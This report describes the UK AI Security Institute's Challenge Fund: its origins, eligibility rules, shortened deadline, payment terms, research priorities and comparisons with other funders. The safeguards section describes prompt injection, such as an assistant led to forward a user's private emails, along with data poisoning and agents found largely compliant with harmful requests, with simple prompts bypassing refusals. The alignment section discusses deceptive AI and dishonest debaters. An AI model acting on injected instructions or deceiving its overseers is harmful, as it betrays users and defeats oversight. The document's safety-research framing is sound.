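# The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund

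## What is the Challenge Fund, and is it still open?

The Challenge Fund was a £5 million UK government grant programme for research on the safety and security of artificial intelligence. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems, opened it on 5 March 2025. Universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply for between £50,000 and £200,000 per project. The fund closed to applications on 1 August 2025, eight months before the deadline given in the first public notice, and no second round has followed.

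### The institute behind the fund

The government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, according to Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. AISI now describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks.

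When the fund opened, AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and ran the fund on its behalf. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT the same month. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. Other DSIT duties went to the business and culture departments, according to the government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page. The Challenge Fund's paperwork therefore names a department that no longer exists.

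Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" earlier, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chaired the Commons science committee, explaining that the new name better reflected AISI's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In the UK government press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, DSIT announced, alongside the new name, a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

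The renaming came in the same week that the UK, like the US, declined to sign an international agreement on AI at a summit in Paris, and Say noted some controversy over signs that the government was losing interest in AI safety. *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, a report in the trade publication Computing, presented the renaming as further evidence that the UK would pursue growth through lightly regulated innovation. On this reading, AISI would give up its work on bias, free speech and the risks of AI and turn to cybersecurity and crime.

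The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objected instead to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, it took AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, as a sign that the government was turning towards such uses. It argued that frontier AI systems have cyber vulnerabilities of their own, so using them for security could make a country less secure.

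Kyle set out the government's case in a written statement to Parliament on 24 February 2025. The House of Lords version, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), begins with the economy. Kyle argued that the government's plan to make Britain a centre of AI innovation could not work unless ministers dealt with the risks. The part relevant to the charge of retreat is in the copy on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. There Kyle promised that AISI would take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. He also cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to support the point that danger may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

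That passage counts against part of Computing's reading, because a mandate limited to hackers and fraudsters would have excluded risks that arise without a malicious user. Computing's report looks sounder on bias and free speech, since nothing in Kyle's examples contradicts it. The Challenge Fund opened 19 days after the Munich announcement and gave an early indication of how the new mandate would affect funding.

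### The launch and its aims

In the launch release, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, UK ministers argued that the £5 million would fund research to make AI systems more secure, which would protect national security and critical infrastructure and earn the public's trust. People and firms that trusted AI would then adopt it, raising productivity and growth. Feryal Clark, the minister for AI and digital government, spoke of removing barriers to adoption and tied the fund to the Plan for Change, the Labour government's programme for its term in office. Ministers were specifically worried that AI was entering financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, where a failure or misuse could cause disruption well beyond the system that went wrong.

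The middle of this chain is the weakest part, and ministers offered no evidence for it. Good safety research sometimes finds that a system deserves less trust than people had placed in it. A grant that produced such a finding would be money well spent on security grounds, but it might not increase adoption.

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, emphasised the research. He named two of the key open questions in technical AI safety: how to align AI systems, so that their goals and actions match what people intend, and how to keep them under human oversight. He said the fund was meant to build evidence about the most urgent risks and find practical remedies. AISI's grants page was closer to Hogarth's account than to the ministers'. It listed the aims as research that fitted AISI's priorities, support for novel projects, and closer ties with academics. AISI told applicants that their results might inform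 its tests of real models and its policy advice. It had four priority areas but welcomed other proposals on safe and secure AI, so the fund covered more than the talk of national security suggested.

The Challenge Fund was the first grant programme to open after the AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the government also billed it as the first grant fund created under the AI Security Institute. Under its old name, AISI had already announced the Systemic Safety Grants, for research on risks that arise as AI spreads through society and infrastructure. It said in *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, published in 2024, that it expected to make around 20 exploratory grants in partnership with UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research. By mid-2025 it had selected 20 projects, and its grants page described that programme as the first grant scheme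 it had delivered.

### What £5 million buys

With the whole £5 million, AISI could have funded 25 projects at the maximum grant of £200,000, 40 at the midpoint of £125,000, or 100 at the minimum of £50,000.

The AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, posted three months after the launch, reported more than a hundred applications from the UK and abroad. AISI could not have funded all of them, even if every proposal had been good enough and every applicant had asked for the minimum.

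### How the deadline moved

Applicants at first had more than a year to apply. The official notice appeared on 5 March 2025 on Contracts Finder, the government's website for public contracts, and commercial tender-listing sites made copies that still show the original deadline. TenderBase's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* (2025), a copy about ten days old, lists it as 31 March 2026. TenderBase is not fully reliable, since its listing has a Liverpool address for the buyer and an upper value of £1 million, but a second copy on another site, also titled *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*, supports the date. That copy dates from about August 2025 and shows the fund still open, with seven months left to apply.

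By then the official deadline had changed. DSIT published a second notice on 3 July 2025, which lists a closing time of 11:59am on 1 August 2025 (Contracts Finder, 2025). The original March notice now lists the same closing time (Contracts Finder, 2025). DSIT last edited both entries on 27 October 2025, almost three months after the fund had closed, so they don't show when the new date first appeared. Both still list a contract start date of 1 April 2026, the day after the original deadline.

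| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | The fund opens, with a deadline of 31 March 2026 |
| 12 June 2025 | AISI holds a second webinar for applicants |
| 3 July 2025 | DSIT publishes a second notice |
| 1 August 2025 | The fund closes to applications |
| 31 March 2026 | The original deadline passes |

The change cut the application period from almost 13 months to just under five, apparently with little warning. In its three-month update, AISI announced easier payment terms and a revised list of priorities, invited people to apply or re-apply, and advertised the June webinar, but did not mention an earlier deadline. A researcher who started an application after attending that webinar had seven weeks to finish it, while one who learned of the fund from the July notice had at most 29 days.

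Neither notice contains a reason for the earlier date, and no official explanation has come to light elsewhere.

### The position in December 2026

The fund remains closed. On its grants page in May 2026, AISI described the listed research priorities as those of past programmes and told visitors that none was accepting applications. It counted three large grant programmes to date, which fits the Systemic Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project, its larger fund for alignment research. Granted AI, a search service for grant-seekers, holds a copy of the page.

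In the August 2026 version of the website for *The Alignment Project*, AISI wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year but expected to run further academic grant programmes. It gave no date, budget or subject for them. News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no sign that one has opened.

AISI's own funding has since grown a great deal. On 24 October 2026, shortly before the Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced a set of AI measures, which Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put at around £600 million. In EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), Elias Mercer added up the separate lines to £621 million, including £415 million for four security programmes. One of the four, AISI, got an extra £120 million, which is 24 times the Challenge Fund's entire budget.

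It is unclear whether any of the £120 million will reach outside researchers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) assigns the money to AISI's testing and research and to developing technical standards. AISI could spend part of a research budget on grants, as it has before, but the Treasury did not commit to this.

Other parts of the package offer money to people outside government, though not obviously for AI safety. The closest in name is a £25 million "challenge fund" for British companies and others working on AI and cyber security. It is part of the National Cyber Shield, a £60 million programme to improve the country's cyber defences with AI, and is unrelated to AISI's Challenge Fund. Reuters also listed £60 million for AI research and procurement contracts, with no indication that safety research would get a share, and £15 million for a prize for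 AI solutions to public policy problems, starting with healthcare. A further £23 million was for research on AI's economic effects. Nothing in the package is clearly meant for academic proposals on alignment or human oversight, the sort of work Hogarth had described in March 2025.

AISI does not regard those problems as solved. In a letter that Burnham cited before a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, AISI warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that AISI also believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed how uncertain it was.

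The government responded that day by giving AISI more to do. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered AISI's expertise to AI companies and other countries. The announcement put the Budget's new money for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils at £500 million, but included no new programme of research grants.

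## Who could apply, and on what terms?

Researchers at eligible academic institutions or non-profit organisations, in the UK or abroad, could apply to the Challenge Fund. AISI set out the detailed rules in an Application Pack and a list of Clarification Questions, neither of which has been found. The nearest substitutes are the equivalent documents for the Alignment Project, which AISI opened on 30 July 2025, two days before the Challenge Fund closed.

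AISI appears to have adapted the Alignment Project's documents from the Challenge Fund's. The first version of the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) includes a question about whether rejected Challenge Fund applicants can reuse their application "for the Challenge Fund". This looks like leftover text, and AISI corrected it two weeks later. The Alignment Project's rules are therefore useful evidence, but they reflect AISI's later practice, and some clearly differ from the Challenge Fund's. For example, the Alignment Project offered grants of up to £1 million and allowed companies to apply.

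### Eligible organisations

AISI's definitions of academic institutions and non-profits for the Alignment Project would have ruled out an informal research group. An academic institution had to be able to receive money from its own country's main research funder, such as the research councils in the UK or the National Science Foundation in the US. A non-profit had to be a legal entity that served a collective, public or social benefit and had registered as such in its home country.

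Independent researchers without a host organisation could not apply to the Challenge Fund, since AISI invited only people based at an eligible institution. For the Alignment Project, however, AISI encouraged independent researchers to apply and said it would usually pair them with an organisation that could receive and manage the grant (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, second version, 2025). There is no sign that it offered this under the Challenge Fund.

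The lead applicant on an Alignment Project grant needed an employment contract with the host for the whole grant period. This ruled out most PhD students as leads, but they could take part as collaborators. Individual consultants could also be collaborators, and the host would pay them and take responsibility for them. If the Challenge Fund had the same rules, an independent researcher could still have joined someone else's bid.

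AISI did not invite companies to apply to the Challenge Fund either. It could admit them to the Alignment Project because some of its funding partners were willing to support businesses, in some cases by buying a stake in them.

It is less clear whether university spin-offs could apply. AISI confirmed that they could apply to the Alignment Project, but that programme was open to companies, which most spin-offs are. A spin-off company probably could not have applied to the Challenge Fund in its own name. A founder who still had a university post could have applied through the university, provided the grant did not pay for the company's commercial work. The template for Alignment Project grants, DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement*, requires grantees to accept that the funded work is not an economic activity and does not subsidise one.

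In the Alignment Project, at least, non-profits that sold goods or services could also face a limit on earlier public support. Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, an organisation that offers goods or services on a market may count as an enterprise whatever its legal form. AISI gave the example of a research body that sells AI models. Such an applicant could be ineligible if it had already received more than £315,000 in minimal financial assistance, a type of public support, over three fiscal years.

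The procurement notices conflicted with AISI's grants page and the launch press release, which both invited non-profits to apply. In the March notice on Contracts Finder (2025), DSIT marked the grant as suitable for small and medium-sized enterprises but unsuitable for "VCSEs", the government's abbreviation for voluntary, community and social enterprises. Many non-profits are voluntary or community organisations. The July notice on Contracts Finder has the same markings.

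The grants page is the better guide, because it was AISI's own description of the programme and both notices refer readers to it. The most likely explanation for the markings is that someone carelessly chose the wrong option on a form designed for government suppliers. The mistake may still have deterred some applicants, since a small charity that saw "No" against its type of organisation had little reason to read further.

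### From expression of interest to kick-off

Applicants used the government's online grants portal and went through two stages. In the first, they completed an eligibility statement and an expression of interest, a short outline of the project.

The Alignment Project's application gives an idea of the work involved. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants had up to 500 words for the problem and their approach, 500 for deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier research. AISI checked each organisation's registration and finances, and did not take an application further if the checks suggested fraud or financial instability.

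AISI then invited shortlisted applicants to write a full application with help from a Research Sponsor, one of its own researchers. In the Alignment Project, sponsors advised on scope, methods, risks and budget, but a separate panel assessed the finished application so that nobody would judge a proposal they had helped to write. But sponsors did review the expressions of interest, so an AISI researcher's view of a topic could decide whether the independent panel saw the proposal. Applicants who were rejected at this stage got no individual feedback.

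Successful applicants signed a grant funding agreement and then held a kick-off meeting with AISI. While the Challenge Fund was open, AISI shortened the stated time for every step:

| Step | At launch | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | within 12 weeks | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Full application with Research Sponsor | 4 to 6 weeks | about 2 weeks |
| Funding decision | within 12 weeks | within 4 weeks |
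| Longest total to a decision | 30 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Start of project, after signing | within 4 weeks | within 2 weeks |

The UK government promised in the launch press release to announce successful projects within 12 weeks, which meant by 28 May 2025 if counted from the opening day. AISI's timetable at launch made this almost impossible, because shortlisting alone could take 12 weeks. Someone who applied on the first day could have waited until 1 October for a decision, two months after the fund closed.

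The revised timetable met the 12-week promise with two weeks to spare, if the 12 weeks ran from the date of each application. Work might have started slightly later, with a kick-off meeting in week 14, if Challenge Fund grantees had two weeks to sign their agreement, as Alignment Project grantees did.

At the Alignment Project's webinar in August 2025, one questioner pointed out that two weeks left no time to recruit researchers before starting. AISI replied that applicants could include recruitment in their timeline and that it would not reject a strong proposal just because the team needed time to hire.

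### Selection criteria and additionality

AISI wanted Challenge Fund proposals to fit its remit, preferably in one of its priority areas, and to show a clear path to impact. They also had to be for research that would not happen without the grant, a requirement known as additionality.

AISI judged Alignment Project proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, impact, and whether the team and its budget were likely to deliver. A proposal had to pass all five tests. According to the guidance, the impact test required tangible outputs, a plan for getting the findings to people who could use them, and some thought about what industry or regulators needed.

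Additionality is not among those five, although Alignment Project applicants had to explain in their budget why they needed the money. Additionality was more prominent in the Challenge Fund. The government said at launch that it would prioritise innovations "that would not be realised without this support".

The requirement is hard to prove because it concerns what would happen if AISI said no. Suppose a non-profit plans a £120,000 project and already has £50,000 from a foundation. It could ask AISI for the other £70,000 and show what that would add. For example, the foundation's money might pay for tests on one AI model, and AISI's would extend them to five. The non-profit's case would be stronger if the foundation would withdraw unless someone else paid the rest, since the whole project would then depend on AISI. If the foundation had agreed to cover the full cost should AISI refuse, the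 non-profit would have no case.

The Challenge Fund did not make grants below £50,000. If the same non-profit already had £80,000, it would be only £40,000 short, so it would have to enlarge the project or look for funding elsewhere.

Applicants in this position would also have needed to disclose their other funding. AISI allowed co-funding in the Alignment Project on condition that applicants declared it. Under DSIT's template, grantees must also report any such funding they have applied for or intend to apply for, and they may not accept it if DSIT objects. Undeclared funding for the same purpose counts as "duplicate funding", and DSIT may report a grantee to the police for obtaining it dishonestly.

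Additionality prevents public money from being spent on work that someone else would have funded. But good proposals tend to attract several funders, so it also gives applicants with strong proposals a reason to approach AISI first and delay asking anyone else.

### Eligible costs and reporting

In June 2025 AISI acknowledged that budgeting had been "a common source of confusion" and published cost guidance for the Challenge Fund. It issued similar guidance for the Alignment Project that summer. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, a grant covered all of a project's eligible costs, which fell into these categories:

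- pay for staff and contractors who worked directly on the project
- materials and minor equipment
- licences and access fees for software, data and cloud computing
- travel, accommodation and meals
- overheads, such as rent and administrative support

Grantees could claim overheads at a flat 20% of labour costs or submit their own calculation for AISI to review. With the flat rate, a £120,000 budget might consist of £90,000 for staff, £18,000 for overheads and £12,000 for everything else. AISI would not pay for training, lobbying, long-term capital spending or the cost of setting up a new organisation. It also excluded contingency funds, so a team whose cloud computing bill was higher than planned would have had to cover the difference or ask for more.

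AISI told Challenge Fund applicants that it might provide computing power or additional funding, case by case. In return, it expected progress updates against financial and other measures, regular progress meetings and a final evaluation report. The Alignment Project's terms were similar but more specific. Grantees typically had a monthly call with the Research Sponsor and could deliver papers, code, experiments or prototypes. They kept the intellectual property but gave the funders a royalty-free licence to use it.

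Some of the terms in DSIT's template would matter a lot to a small organisation. DSIT may change the size or scope of a grant with reasonable written notice, and the template allows termination without a breach on 30 working days' notice. Auditors may examine how the grantee used the money for up to seven years after the agreement ends. The agreement is with the host organisation, and AISI warned Alignment Project applicants that the agreement would end if the lead researcher moved to another university.

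The Challenge Fund's procurement notices list separate terms for international grantees among their attachments. Overseas applicants to the Alignment Project had to budget in pounds. If DSIT chose to pay them in another currency, they had to manage exchange-rate changes and pay the bank charges.

### Payment, before and after June 2025

At launch, AISI planned to pay each grantee once, at the end of the project, after approving the final evaluation report. It would consider part payments at milestones, but these too would come after the grantee had spent the money.

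Prospective applicants asked for a clearer, faster and more accessible programme. In its three-month update, AISI announced that it would switch to paying monthly in arrears to ease cash-flow strain, particularly for smaller organisations. AISI used the first webinar, on 11 March, mainly to guide applicants through the Application Pack. At the second, in June, applicants could ask AISI's research teams about the work those teams wanted to fund.

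Under the revised terms, AISI would consider one payment in advance only in exceptional cases. By contrast, Foresight Institute, a private funder of AI safety work, typically pays a grant in one lump sum, according to its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025).

The change greatly affected how much money a grantee needed at the outset. For example, a small non-profit might have a £120,000 grant for a 12-month project that starts on 1 January and costs £10,000 a month. Under the original rule, it would have had to spend the entire £120,000 and then wait for AISI to approve its final report before receiving anything.

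The dates in DSIT's Alignment Project template are plausible for the monthly rule. The grantee must pay its costs first, then submit a claim by the tenth working day of the following month. DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim. The non-profit would therefore claim its January costs in mid-February and, if DSIT approved the claim immediately, receive £10,000 by mid-March. By then it would have spent £25,000 on all of January's and February's costs and half of March's. The payment would reduce its unreimbursed costs to £15,000, but they would rise to £25,000 again before the next payment arrived.

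| Payment rule | Most the non-profit must advance |
|---|---|
| One payment at the end | £120,000 |
| Two milestone payments, after months 6 and 12 | £75,000 |
| Monthly in arrears, 30 days after approval | £25,000 |
| Monthly in arrears, with no delay | £10,000 |

The milestone figure assumes the same delays as the £25,000 one, and both would rise by £10,000 for every extra month DSIT took to approve a claim. DSIT may also refuse late or incomplete claims. Because AISI tied Alignment Project payments to milestone reports, a research setback could delay payment while salaries still had to be paid.

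The original rule also made the fund less likely to support research that would not otherwise have happened. A large university could easily cover £120,000 for a year, but it could often have found another way to fund the research. A small non-profit was more likely to need the grant and less likely to be able to wait for it. Monthly payment reduced this problem, but £25,000 is still two and a half months of the project's costs. A non-profit that borrowed the money would probably have had to pay the interest itself, because AISI did not list interest as an eligible cost for the Alignment Project.

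## What research did the fund seek, and what did it pay for?

Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists AISI's four priority areas for proposals as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. The questions AISI hoped to answer are fairly well documented, but it is unclear what the fund paid for because no confirmed award has been found.

### The four priority areas

AISI explained the areas to applicants in a separate document, which it revised by June 2025 to match its own research agenda more closely. Neither version has been found, but UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* summarises the first in one sentence. Two longer AISI texts cover much of the same material. *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* is a blog post from soon after the launch that mentions the fund, and *Our Research Agenda* is the text AISI used as the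 model for its revision.

The agenda divides AISI's work into research on risks and research on solutions. The three solutions teams work on safeguards, control and alignment, while societal resilience is one of six risk areas. Cyber misuse and criminal misuse are also risk areas, but neither became a priority area of the fund. This is a little surprising, since Kyle had used cyber-attacks and crime to explain AISI's new name only weeks before. A proposal on AI-assisted fraud would have had to qualify as work on safeguards or as one of the other topics AISI was willing to consider.

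The UK government presented the fund differently in the launch press release, where it stressed protecting critical industries and preventing misuse, and asked for "clear, tangible security solutions". The release included a paragraph on human oversight, but alignment came up only in the quotation from Hogarth. It gave little indication that AISI was also interested in proofs from theoretical computer science.

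Control, in general terms, means keeping capable AI systems under human oversight even if they do not behave as people intend.

### Safeguards

Safeguards are technical measures against people who use an AI system to do harm and against people who tamper with a system that others rely on. In its post, AISI named three problems it wanted progress on.

The first was misuse of models that a company runs on its own computers. The company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor conversations as they happen, reserve the strongest models for vetted users, and fix weaknesses quickly. AISI also wanted defences against insiders and against customers who abuse fine-tuning, a service that lets them train a model further on their own data.

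The second problem was attacks by third parties. An attacker can plant harmful material in a model's training data (data poisoning) or hide instructions in a web page or email that the model will later read (prompt injection). An AI assistant with access to someone's inbox might then forward that person's private messages to the attacker, even though neither its developer nor its user meant any harm.

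The third was open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Monitoring and vetting are largely impossible once a model is on somebody else's computer, and a user can remove its tendency to refuse by training it further. In the agenda, AISI left open whether any feasible solution exists.

AISI already had evidence that existing safeguards were weak. It had built AgentHarm, a set of tests of whether AI agents refuse harmful requests. Agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Leading models were "surprisingly compliant" even when nobody tried to trick them. Simple, reusable prompts could get round the remaining refusals, and the models still worked competently afterwards. AISI's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that a later exercise with the security company Grey Swan had found 62,000 vulnerabilities in agents. Both projects were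 AISI's own work, not products of the fund.

A grant could have paid for a test of "unlearning", which tries to remove a narrow ability from a model while leaving the rest intact. Researchers might try to remove an open-weight model's knowledge of how to attack industrial equipment, then check that it had lost this ability but could still do ordinary programming. Next, they would train it on increasing amounts of relevant text until the ability came back. If a few hundred examples were enough, the method would do little to stop a determined attacker. Such a project needs a small team and some computing time, but no access to a company's unreleased models.

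### Alignment

AISI expects oversight to become unreliable as AI systems grow more capable. In its alignment research, it therefore studies whether developers can prevent a system from attempting harm.

One difficulty is rewarding good behaviour that people cannot judge efficiently, a problem known as scalable oversight. Suppose a model writes a program of 100,000 lines and a reviewer has an afternoon to check it. If the reviewer rewards whatever looks right, training may produce code that looks right but is wrong. In its post, AISI also asked for ways to test alignment methods without depending on human judgement, and for research into which alignment tasks people could safely hand over to AI.

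The agenda is narrower and focuses first on honesty. AISI argued that a deceptive system could hide information that matters for safety, and that people could use an honest one to help with the rest of alignment research. One method it hoped to improve is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Debate should favour the truth if defending a lie is harder than exposing it.

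That may not hold. AISI pointed to the "obfuscated arguments" problem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues described in 2023: a dishonest debater can quickly (in polynomial time) construct an argument that an honest one would need an impractically long (exponential) time to refute. If the two sides needed n² and 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, then at n = 50 the dishonest debater would need 2,500 steps and the honest one about 1.1 quadrillion. AISI was optimistic about finding a solution but expected that it might depend on strict assumptions, which researchers would then have to relax.

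AISI also wanted what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a system will have some property, such as honesty, if its training has converged (settled into a stable result). Training may not converge if the model never tries the behaviour that would have earned the highest reward, so AISI sought work in learning theory on how to make models explore enough.

Even successful training may guarantee honesty only on average. A model that lied once in 10,000 answers could meet that standard even if its one lie concerned the safety of a power station. AISI suggested combining many outputs so that no decision depends on a single answer, but accepted that high-stakes uses would need something more robust.

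This may seem like a lot of work for a £200,000 grant. In a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, the AI Security Institute's alignment team explained how it hoped to make the work manageable. The team would draft a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe, and look for gaps in it. It expected many of the gaps to be well-defined problems in existing fields, so that a complexity theorist, for example, could work on one without first becoming an expert in AI safety.

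Dividing the work this way suits small grants, but a team may solve its part of the problem and find that the larger argument fails for some other reason. For example, AISI recognised in the agenda that an AI system doing alignment research could be perfectly honest and still be wrong.

AISI wanted researchers to test, among other things, whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice. A university team could have two models debate questions whose answers the researchers know, while the judge sees only part of the evidence. The team would first measure whether debate helps the judge. It would then train one model to win with false answers and measure how far the judge's accuracy falls. No drop in accuracy would be encouraging, but stronger models might still mislead the judge.

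### Societal resilience

The post contains no questions on societal resilience, because AISI limited it to misuse and loss of control. The agenda describes societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, so AISI had barely begun its own research on the subject when ministers led their publicity with the protection of finance, healthcare and energy.

The basic problem was ignorance. In the agenda, AISI wrote that it was unclear how critical sectors were using advanced AI, how quickly they would adopt more of it, and how well the UK would cope. It planned to collect data on adoption, supplemented by interviews, case studies and observation in workplaces. It also wanted to model several large-scale risks:

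- people relying too heavily on AI
- markets or communications becoming unstable as many AI agents interact
- unreliable AI output harming people's health or security
- changes in the labour market damaging economic stability
- failures of AI built into critical infrastructure
- the mass spread of AI-generated content

This is broader than UKAuthority's summary of the original priorities, which described the fourth area as building resilience into systems and infrastructure. If that one-line description is accurate, the June revision may have opened the area to social scientists and economists as well as engineers.

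AISI also now intended to identify the risks before developing remedies with experts in each sector, whereas the press release had called for solutions from the outset. A good study of how hospitals use AI would have answered the agenda's questions without being a "tangible security solution".

A fitting project might examine how electricity companies depend on AI. Researchers could visit ten control rooms, list the tasks in which staff use AI, and ask what they would do if it stopped working. They would also record which model each product uses. Even if the companies bought from ten different suppliers, they might all depend on the same model, so one fault could affect them all. Each company would probably miss this because it knows only its own arrangements.

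### Other topics and technical governance

In the July notice on Contracts Finder (2025), DSIT also welcomed "innovative and impactful" topics outside the four areas in the safe and secure development of AI. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, a listing for academics, extends this to "development and/or deployment". The difference matters for technical governance (the technical work that rules and oversight depend on) because much of that work concerns AI systems already in use.

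Evaluation would have fitted the fund better than any other part of technical governance. AISI's stated aims included better tests of safeguards and alignment methods, and the agenda has a separate programme on the science of evaluation. One of its goals is to measure uncertainty when test results are scarce. For example, if a model behaves safely in all of 50 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. A regulator would need about 300 tests without a failure to rule out a rate above 1%.

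Work on standards could also have qualified, at least if it rested on technical research. AISI described turning its findings into international standards and best practice as one of its main routes to influence, and it might also have used grantees' results to advise on international AI governance.

Research on verifying compliance fit the fund less naturally. For example, a team might have proposed a way to check from outside whether a data centre was training a model larger than the law allowed. AISI could have accepted this as another topic, but the agenda contains no line of work on such checks, so the team might have struggled to find a Research Sponsor. Purely legal or political research would have been even harder to justify.

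### Applications and awards

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported more than a hundred applications in its three-month update, which is the only source for the number. All of them were submitted before or around the time AISI revised its priorities. AISI did not explain whether it would judge the proposals it had already received by the old priorities or the new ones.

No total has been published for the number of proposals the fund received over the whole application period. At the end of 2025, Beaumont wrote that AISI's programmes for outside researchers had attracted "thousands of proposals", but that figure covers all of the programmes, not just the Challenge Fund.

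No recipient, award amount, funded research question or finding can be attributed to the Challenge Fund with confidence. The government had promised to announce successful projects, but AISI's grants page from the period lists no recipients, and Beaumont's review reports no awards or results from the fund. Searches for announcements by grantees, papers that acknowledge the fund and answers to parliamentary questions also found nothing.

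DSIT's notice does not show what the fund paid for. Contracts Finder marks it as closed, which can mean that the department is still considering applications or that it received no suitable offers. The contract's start and end dates are the same, so the start date looks like a placeholder and is poor evidence that any project began then.

Timing could explain the missing results. Under the revised timetable, someone who applied on the last day should have had a decision by 10 October 2025. A year-long project that started soon afterwards would have finished only recently, and its papers might not be out yet. Timing is a weaker explanation for the missing names of grantees, which should have been available for more than a year.

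AISI may still have funded projects without announcing them, as the searches did not cover DSIT's spending data, government grant registers or DSIT's annual report. Even the largest grants may be missing from the spending data because of the switch to monthly payment. Departments routinely publish payments above £25,000, but a £200,000 grant spread evenly over 12 months comes to about £16,700 a month. A register that lists whole grants would be a better place to look.

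AISI has several grant programmes and also works directly with outside researchers, so a paper that thanks AISI for funding is evidence that the Challenge Fund paid for the work only if it names the fund or one of its grants.

Without a list of awards, nobody outside government can work out the success rate. If AISI made 25 grants, that would be about one in five of 120 applications but only one in 20 of 500. Nor can outsiders tell whether the money went mostly to safeguards or to alignment, or how much went to researchers outside the UK. Value for money is even harder to judge, because it depends on what the projects found and how much of the £5 million AISI spent.

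## How does the fund compare with other sources of money for this work?

AISI has published figures for its other two grant programmes that are missing for the Challenge Fund, including how many people applied and how many got money. The £5 million Challenge Fund was slightly larger than the Systemic Safety Grants and less than a fifth the size of the Alignment Project. A single philanthropic grant in July 2026 was worth more than all three programmes combined.

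### AISI's other two programmes

The Systemic Safety Grants paid for research on protecting the institutions and infrastructure that are adopting AI. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 300 universities, businesses and non-profits applied, from the UK and abroad. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the assessment. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20 for grants of up to £200,000 each. Just under 7% of applicants therefore received grants, which total at most £4 million.

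The winning projects included studies of AI in high-hazard industries and of AI agents in judicial decisions, and work on training union members about AI risks. The first-named organisation is British for all 20 projects. The only overseas researchers are partners from McGill University and the Mila institute in Canada and Queensland University of Technology in Australia.

The Alignment Project drew a larger and more international pool of applicants than the Challenge Fund. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, posted in February 2026, reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%. The winners came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

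The project's funding grew from over £15 million at the start to £27 million by the time of the awards. If all of it went to the 60 projects, the average award was £450,000, more than twice the Challenge Fund's maximum. Some awards were much smaller. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation in the coalition, announced four awards of $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year.

About one in four applicants for a Systemic Safety Grant passed the first stage, and about one in four of those won funding. In the Alignment Project, only one in eight passed the first stage, but three in five of those won funding. The Challenge Fund used the same two stages as the Alignment Project, so its first stage, a short outline, was probably also the harder one to pass.

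If AISI was as selective with the Challenge Fund, it would have needed roughly 350 applications to find 25 projects, the fewest that could use up £5 million. After three months it had reported only "more than a hundred" applications.

In February 2026, both AISI and the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. By August, AISI said a similar programme was unlikely that year. It gave no reason, but it had lost some of the people who ran the first round. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and other members of its alignment team had left to start Resolution, an alignment research non-profit.

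### Philanthropic and industry funders

Resolution soon had more money than the programme its founders had left. In July 2026 it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. At about $1.34 to the pound, the full amount is worth £119 million, almost exactly what the government added to AISI's budget in October.

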